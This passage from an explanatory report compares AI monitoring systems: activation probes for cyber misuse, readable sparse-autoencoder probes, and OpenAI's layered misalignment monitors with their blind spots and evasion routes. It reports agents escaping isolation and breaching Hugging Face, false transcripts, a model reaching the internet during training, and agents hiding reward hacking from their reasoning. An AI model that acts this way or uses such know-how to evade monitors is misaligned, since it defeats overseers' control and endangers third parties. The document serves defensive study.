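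A transcript monitor also needs retesting when the agent is updated, even if the monitor itself hasn't changed. The new agent may write down less of its reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra does compared with its predecessor, and the same monitor will then catch less. Running the old and new agents on the same set of planted bad tasks shows whether the probe or the transcript monitor has become worse.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

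In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues described probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read only the model's activations on the input, at one layer in the middle of the model. Cyber misuse is hard to detect because attackers' requests closely resemble those of people who defend computer systems, and somewhat resemble ordinary programming questions. A probe that flags too many prompts would annoy many legitimate users.

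The training data contained attacks and harmless requests, in short prompts and in conversations of several turns. Some of the harmless requests deliberately resembled attacks. The researchers tested the probes on data that differed from the training set, including three kinds of attack it did not contain: attacks in very long prompts, existing jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and attacks from automated red-teaming, in which software searches for prompts that defeat the defence.

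Long prompts caused the most trouble. Training on them directly would have required more than ten times the computing resources for similar results, because the hardware has to move so many activations. The researchers therefore looked for pooling rules that would let a probe trained on short prompts work on long ones.

An invented example shows why attention pooling can fail. Suppose one token reveals the attack and scores 4, while every other token scores 0. The probe gives the revealing token 148 times the weight of any other token.

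| Pooling rule | Score in a prompt of 1,000 tokens | Score in a prompt of 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention over the whole prompt | 0.52 | 0.0007 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 |
| Highest attention-weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 3.77 | 3.77 |

With attention over the whole prompt, the ordinary tokens together outweigh the revealing one. The researchers' MultiMax design avoids this by using the maximum. It has several sets of weights $v_1, \dots, v_H$ and adds up the highest score that each set gives to any token:

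$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \max_j \; v_k \cdot y_j$$

where $y_j$ is the activation at token $j$ after a small neural network has transformed it. But a single odd token can set the maximum, and a probe of this kind flagged 82% of very long harmless coding requests.

The probe the researchers selected reduces this problem by weighting its ten-token averages with attention. In the example, an odd token that also scores 4 but has only ordinary weight would raise the average around it to just 0.4. The revealing token still produces an average of 3.77, however long the prompt is.

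Results varied a lot between training runs, so Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from many random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. They also searched for new designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that automatically generates and tests programs. Starting from an attention probe, it found a design that outperformed the other baselines with a probability above 95%, estimated by resampling the test data.

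The study's best probes were about as accurate as prompted classifiers based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and more accurate than one based on the smaller Flash Lite. Eight alternative prompts did not significantly improve the language-model classifier, so a poor prompt probably doesn't explain the result.

They then combined a probe with a language model, using two thresholds $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$:

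- At or below $\tau_1$, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
- At or above $\tau_2$, it treats the prompt as an attack.
- Between the two, it asks the language model.

A system that combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of prompts had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. Another had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. These error rates give extra weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, so a developer that cared more about missed attacks might rank the monitors differently.

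Unlike the refund example, where the reviewer checks everything the probe flags, this system relies on the probe alone at both extremes of its score. This saves more computation but leaves the probe's most confident mistakes uncorrected. An attacker only has to push the score below $\tau_1$ to avoid the language model. Kramár and colleagues found that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Checking a random sample of low-scoring prompts might reveal such attacks, but it would not stop them.

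### Anthropic's classifiers from the same month

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also published in January 2026, describes another system combining probes with a classifier that needs more compute. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* discusses the two papers together and concludes that such combinations can greatly reduce compute use and lower the error rate.

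| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe reads | The user's prompt | The exchange, including the model's response |
| Layers | One, in the middle | Several, combined |
| Misuse | Cyberattacks | Mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

A probe on the prompt can stop a request before the model writes anything, but it also flags attacks that the model would have refused. A probe on the response can account for whether the model is giving dangerous help, which is useful when the prompt looks innocent, for example because the user has disguised the request. However, it may not flag the exchange until the model has written part of the answer.

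To monitor a response as the model writes it, the probe needs a pooling rule that works one token at a time. One option that Kramár and colleagues tested, from earlier work by Cunningham and colleagues, keeps a moving average of the token scores $s_j$:

$$m_j = 0.5\,s_j + 0.5\,m_{j-1}$$

The final score is the highest value that the average $m_j$ reaches. If the average starts at zero, one token with a score of 4 raises it to 2 and a second consecutive one raises it to 3, so a run of suspicious tokens raises the final score more than an isolated one. The monitor only has to store the current average and the highest so far.

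The two systems don't show whether one layer or several is better, because they differ in almost everything else too.

### A thousand readable probes

A developer may want separate probes for prompt injection, cyber misuse and, as Goodfire proposes, reward hacking. In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) describe a way to run many probes at once, each with a decision rule that a person can read.

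Their probes start from the features of a sparse autoencoder, many of which have a readable description. For each feature, the system records whether it was active at the last token, at any token or at least twice. A probe combines a few of these yes-or-no values with logic gates. For the refund agent, such a rule might be

$$\text{flag} = (\text{"amount above price"} \lor \text{"wrong order"}) \land \lnot\,\text{"manager approved"}$$

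which flags the call if the amount is too high or the order is wrong, unless a manager has approved it. Logic gates can also express a condition such as "exactly one of these is true", which a weighted sum of the two features can't.

To choose the inputs, Spanioli and David rank each yes-or-no value $b$ by how differently it behaves in positive and negative examples:

$$|\Pr(b = 1 \mid y = 1) - \Pr(b = 1 \mid y = 0)|$$

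They then build candidate rules in three ways. One simplifies a trained classifier with chip-design software, another searches through possible formulas, and the third trains a network whose units become logic gates. The system keeps the rule that does best on validation data, among those within a size limit.

On 24 classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B, the readable rules used an average of 3.8 features and 3.5 gates and were 80.49% accurate. Probes that used all 16,000 features of one layer were 81.66% accurate. This comparison favours the new method, because its rules could draw on every layer and token, while the probes used only the last token of layer 20. When the rules were limited to the same token and layer, those with up to five gates did 7.64 points worse than the probes. The best probes on raw activations were also more accurate than the rules.

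The savings come from computing only the features that the rules need. A full sparse autoencoder uses memory that the server could otherwise use to store information about the text it is processing, so the server can handle fewer or shorter requests at once. With 1,000 of the new probes running together, the server kept 97 to 98% of its normal speed and 99.8% of the memory available for storing that information.

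Readable rules can also expose a shortcut in the training data. If the rule for wrong refunds depended on a feature for angry language, the builder would notice immediately. But the descriptions of features come from a public database and can be wrong, so a rule that seems sensible still needs testing.

Probes take little compute to run, but checking their alarms can still take a lot of work. If each of 1,000 probes wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tasks, independently of the others, 63% of harmless tasks trigger at least one alarm. Anyone running that many probes has to set a limit on false alarms for the whole collection.

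### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes and uses more resource-intensive methods at each later stage. The system extends the monitoring of internal coding agents that OpenAI described in March. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the July attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in coverage because it began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not active.

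NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* gives these details of the layers:

| Layer | What it examines | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | The agent's activations | Flags possible problems, with a threshold that favours recall over few false alarms |
| 1. Reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Looks for deception, unauthorised actions and manipulation of evaluations |
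| 2. Investigating agent | Available transcripts from the whole task and the purpose of the evaluation | Reconstructs events and can run code in an isolated environment |
| 3. Automated investigation | Network logs, system records and earlier incidents | Compares the transcript with outside evidence and decides whether to alert a person |

Layer 3 guards against false transcripts like those from the July incident. OpenAI uses it only for sensitive work, including evaluations, training runs and internal coding. For other work, a security investigator at layer 2 can alert people directly.

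OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. Diario TI attributes this to uncertainty about whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. That is a good reason to sample at random, since a probe learns from known examples.

Reinforcement learning of frontier models and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", which is ambiguous. Sensitivity is another word for recall, so OpenAI may think the probes miss too much in this work. Or the probes may be so sensitive that they would flag most of it. If they flagged 60% of tasks, the reviewer would still read 62% of them, so the filter would save little work.

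Either reason would fit the two-stage calculation, because a filter makes monitoring cheaper but lowers recall, which is least acceptable where a missed case could do the most damage. The reviewer instead checks these agents at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. When staff alerts are switched on, the most urgent typically reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically.

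OpenAI tries not to teach its models to hide misconduct from the monitors. It has observed agents that kept exploiting flaws in the reward while concealing this in their reasoning. When a monitor flags a training example, OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in training. However, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, staff track how often flags occur during training and consider this when deciding whether to continue or modify a run. This could still favour models that trigger fewer flags, whether or not they behave better, but the pressure is much weaker than it would be if every flagged example were penalised.

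In external deployment, by contrast, OpenAI doesn't routinely send flagged cases to its own staff. Where the product supports it, the system can pause the conversation and show the user what happened, and business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams. The Astra system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes the model's own alignment as the main protection in this setting and monitoring as an additional layer.

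### What the July replay and the September alert show

OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour of the July agents with its new monitors running. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes this would have left enough time to stop them.

This result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and Diario TI notes that the company has published no independent validation. OpenAI also strengthened the system after studying this incident, so the replay is more like testing on training data than on new cases. No misalignment monitors were active in the original evaluations, so much of the improvement may come from having any monitors on, whatever their design.

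The September alert is better evidence because it happened during a live training run. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model reached the internet through a faulty configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its frontier models while it improved their isolation. This is one success, and outsiders don't know how many similar events the system missed.

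Neither result shows how much the probes contributed. If the September run skipped the probes, as frontier training runs now do, the later layers caught the problem without them. In the replay, the reviewer might have raised the same alarm if it had read everything. To measure the probes' contribution, OpenAI could replay many incidents with the probes on and off, keeping the amount of text the reviewer reads the same. It could also publish how often the reviewer finds real problems in the random 5%, which would help outsiders estimate how much the probes miss.

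Outside evaluators may eventually provide such evidence. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors, such as that they cover every internal deployment, would detect an agent operating without authorisation, and are themselves trustworthy. A first pilot with OpenAI had been announced by November 2026.

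### Matching the monitor to the deployment

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that an agent's potential for harm grows with its access and the stakes of its task. The right combination of monitors also depends on what else protects the system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model is in wide use.

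| Situation | Suitable monitor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A shop uses another company's model | Fixed rules on every tool call, and a language model that reads the transcripts | The shop has no access to activations |
| A firm runs an open-weight agent on a few thousand tasks a month | The same, with a probe only if the text monitor misses important cases | Reviewing everything costs less than building a probe |
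| A provider screens millions of prompts for a known kind of misuse | A probe on every prompt, a language model for uncertain cases and a random sample of the rest | The volume is high, and labelled examples are available |
| Users submit very long documents | A probe whose pooling rule and threshold have passed tests on inputs of that length | Results on short prompts may not carry over |
| An agent can make large payments or delete data | A rule or reviewer that holds the call, with human approval above a set limit | An alarm after the action may be too late |
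| A developer's own agents can reach sensitive systems | A language model that reads all reasoning and actions, with checks against independent logs | Missing a case could be very costly, and transcripts can be false |
| A frontier model is in training | Strong isolation and a reviewer on every run, with flags kept out of the reward | Penalising flagged behaviour could teach the model to hide it |
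| The chain of thought is missing or uninformative | A probe alongside an action-only monitor | Activations may contain information that the visible record lacks |
| Investigators are studying an incident | Full transcripts, independent logs and recomputed activations | They have time for expensive methods and need to know why it happened |
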